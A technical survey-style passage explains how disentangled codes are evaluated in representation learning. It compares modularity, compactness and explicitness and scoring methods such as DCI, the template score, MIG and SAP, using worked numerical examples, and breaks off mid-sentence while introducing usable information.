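# Modularity, compactness and explicitness as separate criteria for disentangled codes

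## Factors, latents and the origin of the three criteria

In machine learning, a disentangled code is a learned numerical description of data in which separate coordinates represent separate properties of whatever produced the data. For example, a model might describe each picture of an object with ten numbers, one of which varies with the object's size, another with its colour and another with its position. Researchers hope that such a code will be easier to interpret and reuse, since someone who needs only the size can read it from one number.

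No definition of disentanglement is generally accepted. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) and *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) both start from a 2013 review by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. On that view, a single coordinate responds to changes in a single property and stays nearly constant when the other properties change. This leaves open whether one property may occupy several coordinates if no other property shares them, and how much computation it may take to recover the property.

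Since 2018 researchers have had three separate criteria for disentangled codes. Modularity is the degree to which each coordinate carries information about at most one property. Compactness is the degree to which each property is encoded in one or a few coordinates. Explicitness is the degree to which a simple predictor, typically a linear one, can recover each property from the code. A code can do well on one criterion and badly on another, so a single number for "disentanglement" can be hard to interpret.

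### Factors, codes and probes

A factor is a property that varies across the data and helps generate it. Factors are easiest to study in rendered images, because whoever writes the rendering program chooses the factors. The 3D Shapes collection, which Kim and Mnih used, has 480,000 images of simple scenes, one for each combination of six factors: four object shapes, eight scales, fifteen orientations, and ten colours each for the floor, the wall and the object.

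With real data, someone has to decide what the factors are. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of fruit, whose type and colour are different concepts even though colour depends statistically on type. A latent that carries information about one will therefore carry some information about the other, however good the model is. For this reason, the measures generally assume that the factors are independent.

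An encoder is a function, usually a neural network, that turns an input into a vector called a code. Each coordinate of the code is a latent (also called a code dimension, code variable or unit). A code with more latents than factors is overcomplete. A latent that carries no information about any measured factor is dead.

Many of the codes in this literature come from the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). An encoder maps each input to a distribution over codes, and a decoder rebuilds the input from a code. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises distributions that stray from a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates. The β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues multiplies that penalty by a number β greater than 1, which pushes the latents harder towards independence but usually makes reconstruction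 less accurate.

To find out what a latent carries, researchers compare it with the known factor values, and they have two main tools for this. One is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another, in bits. For a factor v and a latent z it is

I(v; z) = Σ P(a, b) log₂ ( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ),

where the sum runs over every pair of a factor value a and a latent value b. Independent variables have a mutual information of zero. If a factor takes two equally likely values and the latent always reveals which, the mutual information is 1 bit. Latents are mostly continuous, so in practice researchers sort their values into bins first, and Carbonneau and colleagues warn that the estimate shifts with the fineness of the bins.

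The other tool is a probe, a predictor that researchers train afterwards, with the encoder held fixed, to recover a factor from the code. The code's informativeness is how much a probe of any power could recover. A probe uses all the latents at once, whereas mutual information, as the measures here use it, is computed for one latent at a time, so the two can give different estimates of what a latent contributes.

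### Two proposals in 2018

When Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams began studying how to judge a code at the University of Edinburgh, the standard method was visual inspection. Researchers changed a single latent, had the decoder redraw the image, and checked whether only one thing in it had changed. Kim and Mnih object that this is slow and subjective, and that comparing models reliably would require a great many images.

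Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, replaced the inspection with a procedure. They train the model on synthetic data with known factors, compute the code of every input, and fit one probe per factor. They then measure how far the probes depart from a one-to-one match between factors and latents, and how large the prediction errors are. In the ideal case with equal numbers of latents and factors, the code is the list of factors in some order, each perhaps rescaled. An overcomplete code would ideally have the same structure plus some dead latents.

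The departure from one-to-one shows up in an importance table, with one row per latent and one column per factor. Each entry gives the share of that latent in predicting that factor. Eastwood and Williams fill the table in two ways:

- With the lasso, a linear regression whose penalty drives small weights to zero, the entry is the absolute size of the weight. They first scale latents and factors to mean zero and unit variance, since otherwise a weight would depend on the units of measurement.
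- With a random forest, an average over many decision trees, the entry is the fraction of all the splits that use the latent.

*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022), a later extension of the framework, sets the convention that no entry is negative and every column sums to 1. Each row then shows how many factors a latent helps predict, and each column shows how many latents are used to predict a factor. Eastwood and Williams called the row property disentanglement and the column property completeness. They derived a third quantity, informativeness, from the prediction error.

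Karl Ridgeway and Michael Mozer, at the University of Colorado, came to the criteria through work on deep embeddings, which place inputs of the same class near each other so that a system can learn a new class from a few examples. Their training method separated classes along a few coordinates at a time, and they wanted to check whether those coordinates lined up with the underlying factors. In *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss* (2018), they define three criteria, modularity, compactness and explicitness, and state in a footnote that they developed them "in parallel with and independently of" Eastwood and Williams.

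Ridgeway and Mozer also preferred their own measures. They measure modularity with a table of mutual information, sorting each latent into 20 bins of equal width, and explicitness with a logistic regression on the whole code. They objected that the rival method requires someone to set two hyperparameters, the lasso penalty and the depth of the trees. The groups also disagree about the definition of a disentangled code, since Ridgeway and Mozer would leave compactness out of it.

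Ridgeway and Mozer found it encouraging that separate groups had reached essentially the same criteria. The agreement is some evidence, though probably not very strong, that the distinctions are natural, because both groups were reading the same earlier work and Eastwood and Williams present their criteria as already implicit in it.

| Property | Eastwood and Williams | Ridgeway and Mozer |
|---|---|---|
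| Each latent carries at most one factor | disentanglement (D) | modularity |
| Each factor sits in one latent or few | completeness (C) | compactness |
| The factors can be recovered from the code | informativeness (I) | explicitness, if a simple probe suffices |

"Disentanglement" is the name of both the whole idea and the first criterion, so a paper that reports high disentanglement may be reporting only that its latents do not mix factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, call the Eastwood and Williams score "DCI Disentanglement" to avoid this confusion. "Completeness" can also mislead, because it concerns only how concentrated each factor is, not whether the code covers every factor. Carbonneau and colleagues adopt Ridgeway and Mozer's names for all three criteria.

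The third row of the table is also a looser match than the other two. Informativeness, as Eastwood and Williams measure it, depends on the probe, because a linear probe extracts only what the code represents in linear form, while a stronger one may extract more. Eastwood and colleagues point out that Ridgeway and Mozer's explicitness is the informativeness score with a linear probe. *DCI-ES* separately scores how much information a code contains and how easily a probe can extract it.

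### What earlier measures covered

According to Ridgeway and Mozer, earlier measures covered only some of the criteria, and the one by Higgins and colleagues covered only modularity. That measure uses pairs of images that share the value of one factor, such as scale, and differ at random in the rest. For each latent, it averages the absolute difference between the two codes over many pairs. A linear classifier then predicts the shared factor from these averages, and its accuracy is the score. Because the classifier can combine latents freely, the measure does not favour codes that represent a factor with a single latent.

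Kim and Mnih raised this objection. Their measure holds one factor fixed over a batch of images, divides each latent by its standard deviation over the full data, and picks the latent that varies least. A majority vote over many batches assigns each latent to a factor. Ridgeway and Mozer credit this approach with measuring modularity and compactness, but not explicitness. Compactness seems to describe the measure's aim better than its procedure. If two latents copy the same factor, the vote can assign both to it without lowering the score.

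The idea of checking rows and columns is older than any of this. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent source signals from recordings that mix them. If a matrix A mixes the sources and a learned matrix W unmixes them, the product P = WA shows how much of each source ends up in each output. Ideally P has one nonzero entry in every row and every column: the outputs are then the sources, perhaps reordered and rescaled. Yang and Amari (1997), in *Adaptive On-Line Learning Algorithms for Blind Separation*, measured the distance from this ideal by

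E = Σᵢ ( Σⱼ |pᵢⱼ| / maxₖ |pᵢₖ| − 1 ) + Σⱼ ( Σᵢ |pᵢⱼ| / maxₖ |pₖⱼ| − 1 ).

The first sum runs over the rows and grows when an output contains more than one source, while the second runs over the columns and grows when a source appears in more than one output. If P has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1), the first output contains the second source with weight 0.5, which adds 0.5 to the row sum. The second source therefore appears in both outputs, which adds 0.5 to the column sum, so E = 1. Amari, Cichocki and Yang had already used this formula before 1997, as a "performance index" in *A New Learning Algorithm for Blind Signal Separation*.

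Eastwood and Williams recognise the two sums in the 1997 paper as counterparts of their disentanglement and completeness, but they keep the scores separate and allow more latents than factors. Separate scores matter in such an overcomplete code because the rows of P can be perfect while the columns are not. In ICA, P is square and invertible, so if every row has a single nonzero entry, every column must too. Otherwise, two rows would have their entries in the same column and be multiples of each other, and P would not be invertible. Adding the two sums therefore hides little about perfect codes in ICA. ICA also did not need a third term for explicitness, because a linear map can always recover the sources when P is invertible.

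### A running example

A small invented code makes the definitions concrete. Three independent factors generate the data: size, hue and angle. Size and hue are plain numbers, each scaled to unit variance, and angle runs evenly round a full circle. The code has four latents:

- z1 = 0.75 size + 0.25 hue
- z2 = 0.25 size + 0.75 hue
- z3 = cos(angle)
- z4 = sin(angle)

So z1 and z2 each mix two factors, while z3 and z4 divide one factor between them. The code is overcomplete and has no dead latent. It also loses nothing, since the four numbers together determine all three factors. Its importance table is:

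| Latent | Size | Hue | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| z2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| z3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| z4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Solving the first two equations for size gives size = 1.5 z1 − 0.5 z2, and a linear probe with enough data and a negligible penalty would find these weights. Their absolute values add up to 2, so the entries for size are shares of 0.75 and 0.25. Both latents have variance 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so scaling them to unit variance multiplies both weights by the same factor and leaves the shares unchanged. Hue works the same way with the two latents exchanged.

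The shares equal the coefficients of the original mix only because the mix is symmetric. In general, the table shows how much a probe uses each latent, which is not quite the same as what the latent contains. The weight of −0.5 subtracts the hue component of z1. If z2 were pure hue, it would contain no information about size, but the probe for size would still give it a share of about 0.24.

The entries of 0.5 in the angle column assume a nonlinear probe that recovers the angle and relies on z3 and z4 equally. An exact reading needs both the cosine and the sine, because an angle has the same cosine as its reflection across the horizontal axis and the same sine as its reflection across the vertical axis. A linear probe would give a different column. For an angle measured from 0 to 2π, it would put all its weight on the sine and predict the angle only roughly.

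## Modularity, or at most one factor in each latent

In the running example, z3 and z4 are modular under Ridgeway and Mozer's definition, but z1 and z2 are not, because each carries information about two factors. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) instead define a latent as modular if its value is a function of at most one factor. The two definitions usually classify the same latents as modular when the factors are independent, but they can give different results when the factors are correlated.

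### Single latents and blocks of latents

Ridgeway and Mozer also give a version of modularity for groups of latents. A code is modular in this sense if its latents divide into separate blocks that each respond to only one factor. In the running example, z3 and z4 form such a block for the angle.

Applying modularity to blocks instead of single latents changes little if each block responds to only one factor, because no latent in the block can then respond to another. The block version is weaker when several factors may count as one. Eastwood and Williams, for example, tested their measures on pictures of teapots with separate factors for the amounts of red, green and blue. A block of three latents that mix these amounts fails when each latent is tested separately, but passes if the three amounts count as one factor, colour. Similarly, z1 and z2 form a modular block if size and hue count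 as one factor.

Because modularity requires at most one factor in each latent, a dead latent is modular, and so is a latent that encodes its one factor very imprecisely. Removing z1 and z2 from the running example would make the code perfectly modular, even though it would then contain nothing about size or hue. Ridgeway and Mozer acknowledge this limitation of their own modularity score and use explicitness to check whether the code covers every factor.

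### The template score

Ridgeway and Mozer score each latent in four steps:

1. They estimate the latent's mutual information with every factor, which gives one row of a table.
2. They write down a template for that row, which keeps the largest value and has zeros everywhere else.
3. They add up the squared differences between the row and the template. These are the squares of all the values except the largest.
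4. They divide the sum by the square of the largest value times N − 1, where N is the number of factors, and subtract the result from 1.

With m_max for the largest value in the row, the score is

1 − ( Σ mₖ² ) / ( m_max² (N − 1) ),

where the sum runs over the other factors. A latent that is informative about a single factor scores 1, and a latent that is equally informative about all of them scores 0. The score of the whole code is the plain mean over its latents.

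To compare the formulas, we can treat the entries in z1's importance row, (0.75, 0.25, 0), as if they were mutual informations. The row differs from its template only in the entry 0.25, whose square is 0.0625. Dividing this by 0.75² × 2 = 1.125 and subtracting the result from 1 gives z1 a score of 0.94. z2 also scores 0.94, z3 and z4 score 1, and the whole code scores 0.97.

### The DCI score

Eastwood and Williams start from the importance table. They divide each row by its sum, so that the entries become shares p₁, …, p_N, and score the latent by

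D = 1 + Σ pₖ log_N pₖ,

which is 1 minus the entropy of the shares. The base of the logarithm is the number of factors, so the entropy is 1 when a latent matters equally for predicting every factor, and D is then 0. If the latent matters for only one factor, the entropy is 0 and D is 1.

For z1 the entropy is −(0.75 log₃ 0.75 + 0.25 log₃ 0.25) = 0.51, so D is 0.49. Again, z2 gets the same score as z1, and z3 and z4 get 1.

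To score the whole code, Eastwood and Williams average the latents' scores, weighting each latent by its share of all the importance in the table. The rows of the running example sum to 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the weights are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the weighted average is 0.66. The angle has two latents but no more weight than size or hue. A dead latent has a weight of zero.

### Why the scores differ

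Most of the gap between 0.94 and 0.49 comes from how the two metrics treat small values. In the row of z1, the entry for hue is a third of the entry for size. Squaring turns the third into a ninth, and dividing by N − 1 halves it again, so the score is only 1/18 below perfect. Without the squaring, z1 would get 0.83. Entropy is more sensitive to small shares, so the share of 0.25 contributes more to it than the share of 0.75 does. Carbonneau and colleagues blame the division by the largest value for template scores that were "wrongfully optimistic" in most of their tests.

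Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, propose a score that avoids both squares and logarithms. They take the largest value in a row as a fraction of the row's sum, and rescale the result so that it runs from 0 to 1. The three formulas can give quite different results for the same row:

| Row | DCI | Template | Largest share, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
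| (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two middle rows show that the formulas can also rank latents differently. The largest share is the same for both latents, but the DCI formula gives a higher score to the one that two factors share equally, while the template formula gives a higher score to the one with one dominant factor and two weaker ones. Rescaling the scores would not remove this difference in ranking.

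The score depends on the table of values as well as the formula. If size and hue are normally distributed, z1 carries 1.66 bits about size and 0.08 bits about hue. The template score is then 0.999, and even the DCI formula gives 0.84 on these values. Locatello and colleagues therefore treat building the table and reducing it to a number as separate choices, and compute scores for every combination. The choice of probe also has a large effect. For a code from principal components analysis, Eastwood and Williams report a disentanglement score of 0.29 with the lasso and 0.50 with a random forest.

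Versions of the score also differ in how they treat dead latents, whose template score is zero divided by zero. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) sets it to 0. Under that convention, one extra dead latent would lower the running example's score from 0.97 to 0.78, although a dead latent does not violate the definition of modularity. Hsu and colleagues instead remove latents that barely vary before computing the average.

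### When factors depend on one another

In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) object to any definition of modularity based on what a latent predicts. If two factors are correlated, a latent that exactly equals one of them also predicts the other, and so fails such a definition.

Suppose a collection of fruit pictures has two equally common shapes, banana and strawberry, and two equally common colours, yellow and red. Shape and colour match in 90% of the pictures. A latent that copies the shape carries 1 bit about shape and 0.53 bits about colour. Its template score is 1 − 0.53² = 0.72, and no latent that keeps all the information about shape can score higher. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) concludes more generally that a latent cannot be both modular in the original sense and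 fully informative about a factor that depends on another.

The objection seems weaker against the DCI score. Its importance table comes from probes that use the whole code, so if another latent copies the colour, a probe for colour gains nothing from the shape latent. This fits the results of a test by Almudévar and Ortega, who built codes by hand from four factors and varied how strongly the factors depended on each other. When the factors were strongly dependent, the template score fell short of its maximum even for a code with one latent per factor, whereas DCI disentanglement hardly changed with the degree of dependence. But if the code has no good latent for colour, the probe will use the shape latent, and the objection applies again.

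One remedy is to condition on the other factors. Dorrell and colleagues measure how much information a latent gives about each factor when all the others are known, as a fraction of the remaining uncertainty about that factor. In the fruit example, someone who knows the colour still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the shape, and the shape latent removes all of it. Someone who knows the shape learns nothing more about the colour from this latent. The row is therefore (1, 0), and the latent gets a perfect score.

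Conditioning also detects mixtures that ordinary mutual information misses. For example, a latent might record only whether two independent, evenly split binary factors agree. It has no mutual information with either factor alone, so it appears uninformative. But once one factor is known, the latent determines the other.

### Consistency and restrictiveness

Shu and colleagues replace prediction with resampling. They start with a model that generates pictures from latents, and ask what happens to a factor such as size when some latents change and others stay fixed:

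- A latent is consistent with size if the size never changes as long as that latent stays fixed, whatever the other latents do.
- A latent is restricted to size if changing that latent alone changes nothing except the size.

A latent disentangles size if it is both consistent with size and restricted to size. Neither property implies the other. Suppose a model with two latents, a and b, generates pictures with size = a + b and colour = b. Changing a alone changes only the size, so a is restricted to size. But a is not consistent with size, because size also depends on b. Restrictiveness also differs from modularity, because a = size − colour and so carries information about both factors.

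The same definitions work in the other direction, from factors to latents, and this is how Shu and colleagues test an encoder. To check consistency with one factor, they draw a value for it, and then draw the remaining factors twice from their distribution given that value. They encode both inputs and compare the latent's values, z and z′. The normalised score is

1 − E[(z − z′)², factor shared] / E[(z − z′)², inputs unrelated].

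For z1 and size in the running example, only the hue component differs between the two inputs, and the score is 1 − 0.125/1.25 = 0.90. In the fruit example, the latent that copies the shape scores 1 no matter how strongly colour depends on shape, because the latent changes only when the shape changes.

Both properties also apply to sets of latents and factors. A set is consistent exactly when its complement is restricted, and the union of consistent sets is also consistent. So if every single factor is consistent, the model is fully disentangled. For example, all the factors other than size are then consistent as a set, which makes size restricted.

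If only one factor is consistent, it is not guaranteed to be restricted too. But Shu and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two properties in 864 models trained on 3D Shapes, even though the supervision for each model targeted only one of them. They attribute the correlation to the models' built-in tendencies, and think it has misled other researchers into believing that training on pairs of images with a shared factor is enough to disentangle that factor, when such training guarantees only consistency.

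To test an encoder for consistency, researchers need pairs of inputs that share the value of one factor while the other factors vary as they normally do, but they don't need to know that value. The theory assumes that every factor can be recovered exactly from the input. Some of the rules for combining sets also require that the possible combinations of factor values be connected by steps that change one set of factors at a time. This requirement would fail if every banana were yellow and every strawberry red, because fruit and color would have to change together.

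Consistency alone does not ensure coverage, since a constant latent is consistent simply because it never changes. Shu and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the model to reproduce the distribution of the data.

Resampling also becomes more lenient as dependence grows. In the fruit example, a latent that copies the colour should fail as a latent for shape, and with independent factors its consistency score would be 0. But here two pictures of the same shape differ in colour only 18% of the time, against 50% for unrelated pictures, so the score is 1 − 0.18/0.50 = 0.64. Almudévar and Ortega want a score to behave roughly this way, because in such data the colour reveals most of the information about the shape. Their view is reasonable as long as the code is used on similar data. If yellow strawberries became common, the same latent would be a poor guide to shape, and one could hardly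 have predicted this from the earlier score.

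## Compactness, or few latents for each factor

Modularity does not limit how many latents can encode the same factor. If ten latents each held a copy of an object's size, all ten would be modular, but the code would not be compact.

Compactness has a strict and a loose definition. Eastwood and Williams ask for a single latent per factor. Ridgeway and Mozer ask for "only one or a few", and van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, allow "one or few", without fixing a limit. In the running example, the angle occupies two latents, so it fails the strict definition but arguably meets the loose one. The same is true of size and hue, which each occupy z1 and z2. The usual scores are based on the strict definition, with one latent per factor as the ideal.

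Both forms allow several factors to share a latent. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, consider pictures of rectangles that differ only in length and width. Any code with a single latent is compact for these pictures, because neither factor can occupy a second latent. If length and width are whole numbers from 1 to 9, the latent could be 10 × length + width, which determines both factors but is not modular. The code (length, length², width, width³) is modular but not compact, because each factor occupies two latents.

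### The case for compactness

Ridgeway and Mozer would leave compactness out of the definition of disentanglement, but they accept that it makes a code easier to interpret. If one latent encodes size, we can explain how the code represents size just by identifying that latent and describing how its value relates to size. If several latents encode it, we must also explain how they combine, and someone who has found one of them still has to look for the others.

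A compact code is also easier to manipulate. In *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) list intervention, which means changing a few latents and observing the effect, among the uses of disentangled codes. They warn that if two latents correlate strongly with the same factor, varying one alone may produce unrealistic pictures. When a factor occupies several latents, changing only one can produce a combination that never occurs in the data. In the running example, an angle of 0 gives z3 = 1 and z4 = 0. Changing only z3 to 0 gives (0, 0), which is not the code of any angle, so a decoder may not draw a sensible picture from it.

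How much compactness helps with intervention also depends on modularity. The rectangle code 10 × length + width has only one latent to change, but moving it through its range changes both length and width.

Researchers disagree about how much compactness matters. Van Steenkiste and colleagues call it "a point of contention", and Hsu and colleagues rank it below modularity and explicitness. Ridgeway and Mozer object that two latents represent some factors, such as angles, better than one.

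### The completeness score

Eastwood and Williams score compactness, which they call completeness, by applying their entropy formula to the columns of the importance table. If a factor's column contains the shares p₁, …, p_M, where M is the number of latents, its score is

C = 1 + Σ pⱼ log_M pⱼ.

A factor that relies on one latent scores 1, and a factor that relies equally on every latent scores 0. Eastwood and Williams call the second case "maximally overcomplete". Here "overcomplete" describes how one factor is spread across latents, not a code with more latents than factors.

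In the running example, M is 4. The size column is (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0), with an entropy of −(0.75 log₄ 0.75 + 0.25 log₄ 0.25) = 0.41, so size scores 0.59. Hue has the same shares in the opposite order and also scores 0.59. The angle has two shares of 0.5 and scores 0.50. The whole code scores 0.56, the mean over the factors, which need no weights because every column sums to 1.

The result depends on the probe, as it does for modularity. If two latents are exact copies, a lasso probe may assign weight to only one of them, and the factor then looks perfectly compact.

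### How code length changes the score

For a factor that relies equally on k latents, the formula reduces to C = 1 − log_M k. The score therefore depends on the length of the code as well as on the number of latents that carry the factor:

| Latents that share the factor equally | Code of 4 | Code of 10 | Code of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
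| 10 | – | 0 | 0.50 |

The score rises along each row after the first, although nothing about the factor has changed. A score of 0.50 can mean two latents in a code of 4 or ten latents in a code of 100. Dead latents count towards the length, so adding 96 of them to the running example would raise its completeness from 0.56 to 0.87. Its DCI modularity score would stay the same, because dead latents have no weight in it.

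Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for. It measures how concentrated a factor is relative to the worst possible case, an even spread over all the latents, and a longer code has more latents to spread over. The score does not directly give the number of latents someone has to inspect, but one can convert it into an effective number of latents, M^(1 − C), which is the number of equally important latents that would give the same score. This number is about 1.8 for size and 2 for the angle, and adding dead latents does not change it.

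Eastwood and Williams avoided the problem in their comparison by giving every model ten latents. With a random forest as the probe, the β-VAE's completeness on the teapot pictures was 0.97 for the amount of blue but only 0.28 for azimuth, the horizontal viewing angle. These scores correspond to about 1.1 and 5.2 effective latents. The mean over all five factors, 0.76, hides this difference. They also tested InfoGAN, an image generator trained to make its latents recoverable from the pictures it generates. It scored 0.59 for azimuth, or about 2.6 effective latents, which fits their observation that it used three.

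### The mutual information gap

Two other widely used scores compare only the two best latents for each factor. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the mutual information gap, or MIG. For N factors it is

MIG = (1/N) Σₖ ( I₁(k) − I₂(k) ) / H(vₖ),

where I₁(k) and I₂(k) are the largest and second-largest mutual information that any latent has with factor vₖ. H(vₖ) is the factor's entropy, the uncertainty about its value in bits before anyone looks at the code. For a factor with finitely many values, no latent can remove more uncertainty than this, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

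Chen and colleagues give two reasons for subtracting the second-best latent's score. First, if the latents are a rotated version of the factors, several latents carry information about the same factor, and the gap shrinks. Second, if one latent already represents a factor reliably, other latents do not need to represent it too.

They illustrate this with 200 β-VAEs trained with different settings, comparing MIG with the earlier measure of Higgins and colleagues. The model whose rankings on the two measures differed most ranked above 75% of the others on the earlier measure, but above only 26% on MIG. It had two latents for rotation that mirrored each other almost exactly. Its position latents were also not aligned with the position factors, so duplication was probably not the only reason for the low MIG.

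A low MIG can also mean that no latent carries much information about the factor. If the best latent removes half the uncertainty and the others remove none, the factor is perfectly compact, but its gap is 0.5. Sometimes the pictures limit the score. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so pictures of squares at 40 evenly spaced angles show only ten distinguishable orientations. The largest possible gap for the angle is then log₂ 10 / log₂ 40 = 0.62. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but expect it only in simple datasets.

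### Separated attribute predictability

Kumar and colleagues proposed separated attribute predictability, or SAP, which replaces mutual information with the accuracy of a prediction from one latent:

SAP = (1/N) Σₖ ( S₁(k) − S₂(k) ),

where S₁(k) and S₂(k) are the best and second-best scores for predicting factor vₖ. For a numerical factor, the prediction score is R², the fraction of the factor's variance that a straight-line fit explains. For a categorical factor, it is the accuracy of a classifier that sets thresholds on the latent, averaged over the categories. Dead latents get a prediction score of 0.

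In the running example, z1 explains 90% of the variance in size and z2 explains 10%, so the gap for size is 0.80. Hue has the same gap. For an angle measured from 0 to 2π, the sine explains 61% of the variance and the cosine explains none, so the gap is 0.61. The angle's MIG would be 0, because the sine and cosine carry equal information about it.

The difference arises because a straight line fits curved relationships poorly. Sepliarskaia and colleagues show that this can make the SAP score too low or too high. In one example, two factors range evenly from −1 to 1, and each latent is the fifteenth power of one factor. The code is perfectly compact, but its SAP score is only 0.32. In another, two latents copy the factors and a third is the sum of their twenty-fifth powers. Each factor affects two latents, but they report a SAP score of 0.98. The formula gives about 0.90, which is still high.

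### Two copies or four

Both gap scores use only the two best latents, so they don't measure how many others carry the factor. If two latents hold exact copies of a factor, its gap is 0, and it is still 0 if there are four copies, as Carbonneau and colleagues confirmed in a test. Going from two copies to four would lower completeness from 0.70 to 0.40 in a code of ten latents, if the copies had equal shares in the importance table. The gap scores also aren't affected by weaker traces of the factor in other latents. Suppose the best latent removes 50% of the uncertainty about a factor and the next removes 10%. The gap is 0.4 whether the remaining latents remove nothing or 10% each.

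*Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (Julka, Wang and Granitzer, 2024) proposes a compactness score that uses every latent. Each latent's mutual information with the factor is divided by the whole code's information about that factor. The score is the largest of these values minus the root mean square of the others. In a code of ten latents, the score is 0.67 if two latents are copies of the factor and 0.42 if four are. The root mean square includes latents that carry no information about the factor, so the score still depends on code length. With two copies, it is 0.42 in a code of 4 latents and 0.90 in a code of 100.

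### Why the gap scores mostly measure compactness

The scores of Chen and colleagues and of Kumar and colleagues both compare the entries within each column, and neither checks whether a factor's best latent also carries other factors. Sepliarskaia and colleagues therefore classify both scores as measures of compactness, as do Julka and colleagues, although the original papers presented them as measures of disentanglement in general. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) also concludes that MIG "in fact measures completeness".

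Suppose two independent factors each take four equally likely values, and one latent takes a different value for each of the 16 combinations. This latent determines both factors, so if the other latents carry no information about them, MIG is 1, its maximum, even though the latent mixes the two factors.

This can happen in training. *FAVAE* (2019) describes a VAE for sequences, tested on simulated reaching movements with factors such as the goal position and the curvature of the path. When one latent was enough to reconstruct the data, a large β gathered all the factors into it, and MIG became large. The experiments excluded such cases. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a latent can capture several factors even when the SAP score is high, but they expect correlated factors to often be the cause. In the example of the 16 combinations, however, the factors are independent.

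MIG mostly measures compactness, but it also detects mixing when the mixing spreads each factor over several latents, as a rotation usually does. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) reports DCI disentanglement alongside MIG to cover the cases that MIG misses.

The gap scores can also be low for a modular code. Kumar and colleagues compared a β-VAE with their own DIP-VAE-I, whose training pushes the latents to be uncorrelated and keeps the variance of each near 1. On pictures of simple shapes, DIP-VAE-I scored slightly higher than the β-VAE on Higgins and colleagues' measure (98.7 against 95.7) but much lower on SAP (0.19 against 0.55). Kumar and colleagues suspect that keeping every latent active made DIP-VAE-I split factors, because the code had many more latents than the data had factors. If so, its low SAP score comes more from a lack of compactness than from a mixing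 of factors. They suggest grouping correlated latents before computing the score when several latents follow the same factor.

The names of the criteria still cause confusion. *Structural Equation-VAE* (2025) uses MIG, SAP and the DCI scores, but swaps Eastwood and Williams's definitions of disentanglement and completeness. It describes disentanglement as how far each factor is concentrated in a single latent, and completeness as how specific each latent is to one factor.

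## Explicitness, or how simply a factor can be read from the code

A code can contain a factor in full and still be hard to read. In the earlier rectangle code, 10 × length + width, a single latent determines both factors. If all combinations are equally common, a straight-line fit to that latent explains 99% of the variance in length but only 1% of the variance in width, because width is the latent's last digit, which a straight line cannot recover.

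The code is thus fully informative about both factors, but far more explicit about length than about width.

### One bit in two codes

Ridgeway and Mozer illustrate explicitness with two binary factors, a colour (red or magenta) and a symbol (o or x). In one code, the horizontal latent gives the colour and the vertical latent gives the symbol, so a straight line separates the o's from the x's. In another, no straight line separates them, although each point's position still determines its symbol. This happens, for example, if the four combinations lie along a line in the order red o, red x, magenta o, magenta x.

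Both codes carry the full 1 bit of information about the symbol, so mutual information does not distinguish them. Ridgeway and Mozer call the first code more explicit because recovering the symbol from it takes less computation.

They also count missing information as a lack of explicitness, so their criterion covers both how much information the code contains and how easy it is to use. If noise scatters the points until the o's and x's overlap, no decoder can recover the symbol every time, and the code fails the criterion however simple its layout.

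### Simple for which reader

Ridgeway and Mozer see an implicit ordering of decoders by simplicity in the literature. The simplest compares a single latent with a threshold, the next applies a threshold to a weighted sum of all the latents, and the third combines several such thresholds.

A factor counts as simple to read if a weighted sum of the code's elements is enough to identify its value. In deep learning, a code often feeds into another network layer, where each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a fixed function. If a linear boundary separates codes with one value of a factor from the rest, a single unit can detect that value.

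This is a good argument for using one layer, but how easily a factor can be read depends on the type of decoder. A network with a hidden layer can combine several thresholds, so it needs only a little extra computation to read the code with the alternating symbols. A decision tree tests one latent at a time, so weighted sums are hard for it to read. In the running example, a linear probe can represent size = 1.5 z1 − 0.5 z2 exactly, but a tree has to approximate it in small steps. Someone who inspects latents one by one probably reads the code more like a tree than like a linear probe.

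Ridgeway and Mozer accept that explicitness depends on the classifier that reads the code. Their example is a factor with four values. If the values are suitably spread over two latents, a single line can separate any one of them from the other three. If they lie along one latent, it takes two thresholds to isolate either of the middle values. But a Gaussian classifier, which models each value as a bell-shaped cloud of points and picks the most likely cloud, can read both codes.

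Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this dependence into a definition. They fix a family V of predictors that the reader may use, and define the usable information in a code z about a factor v as

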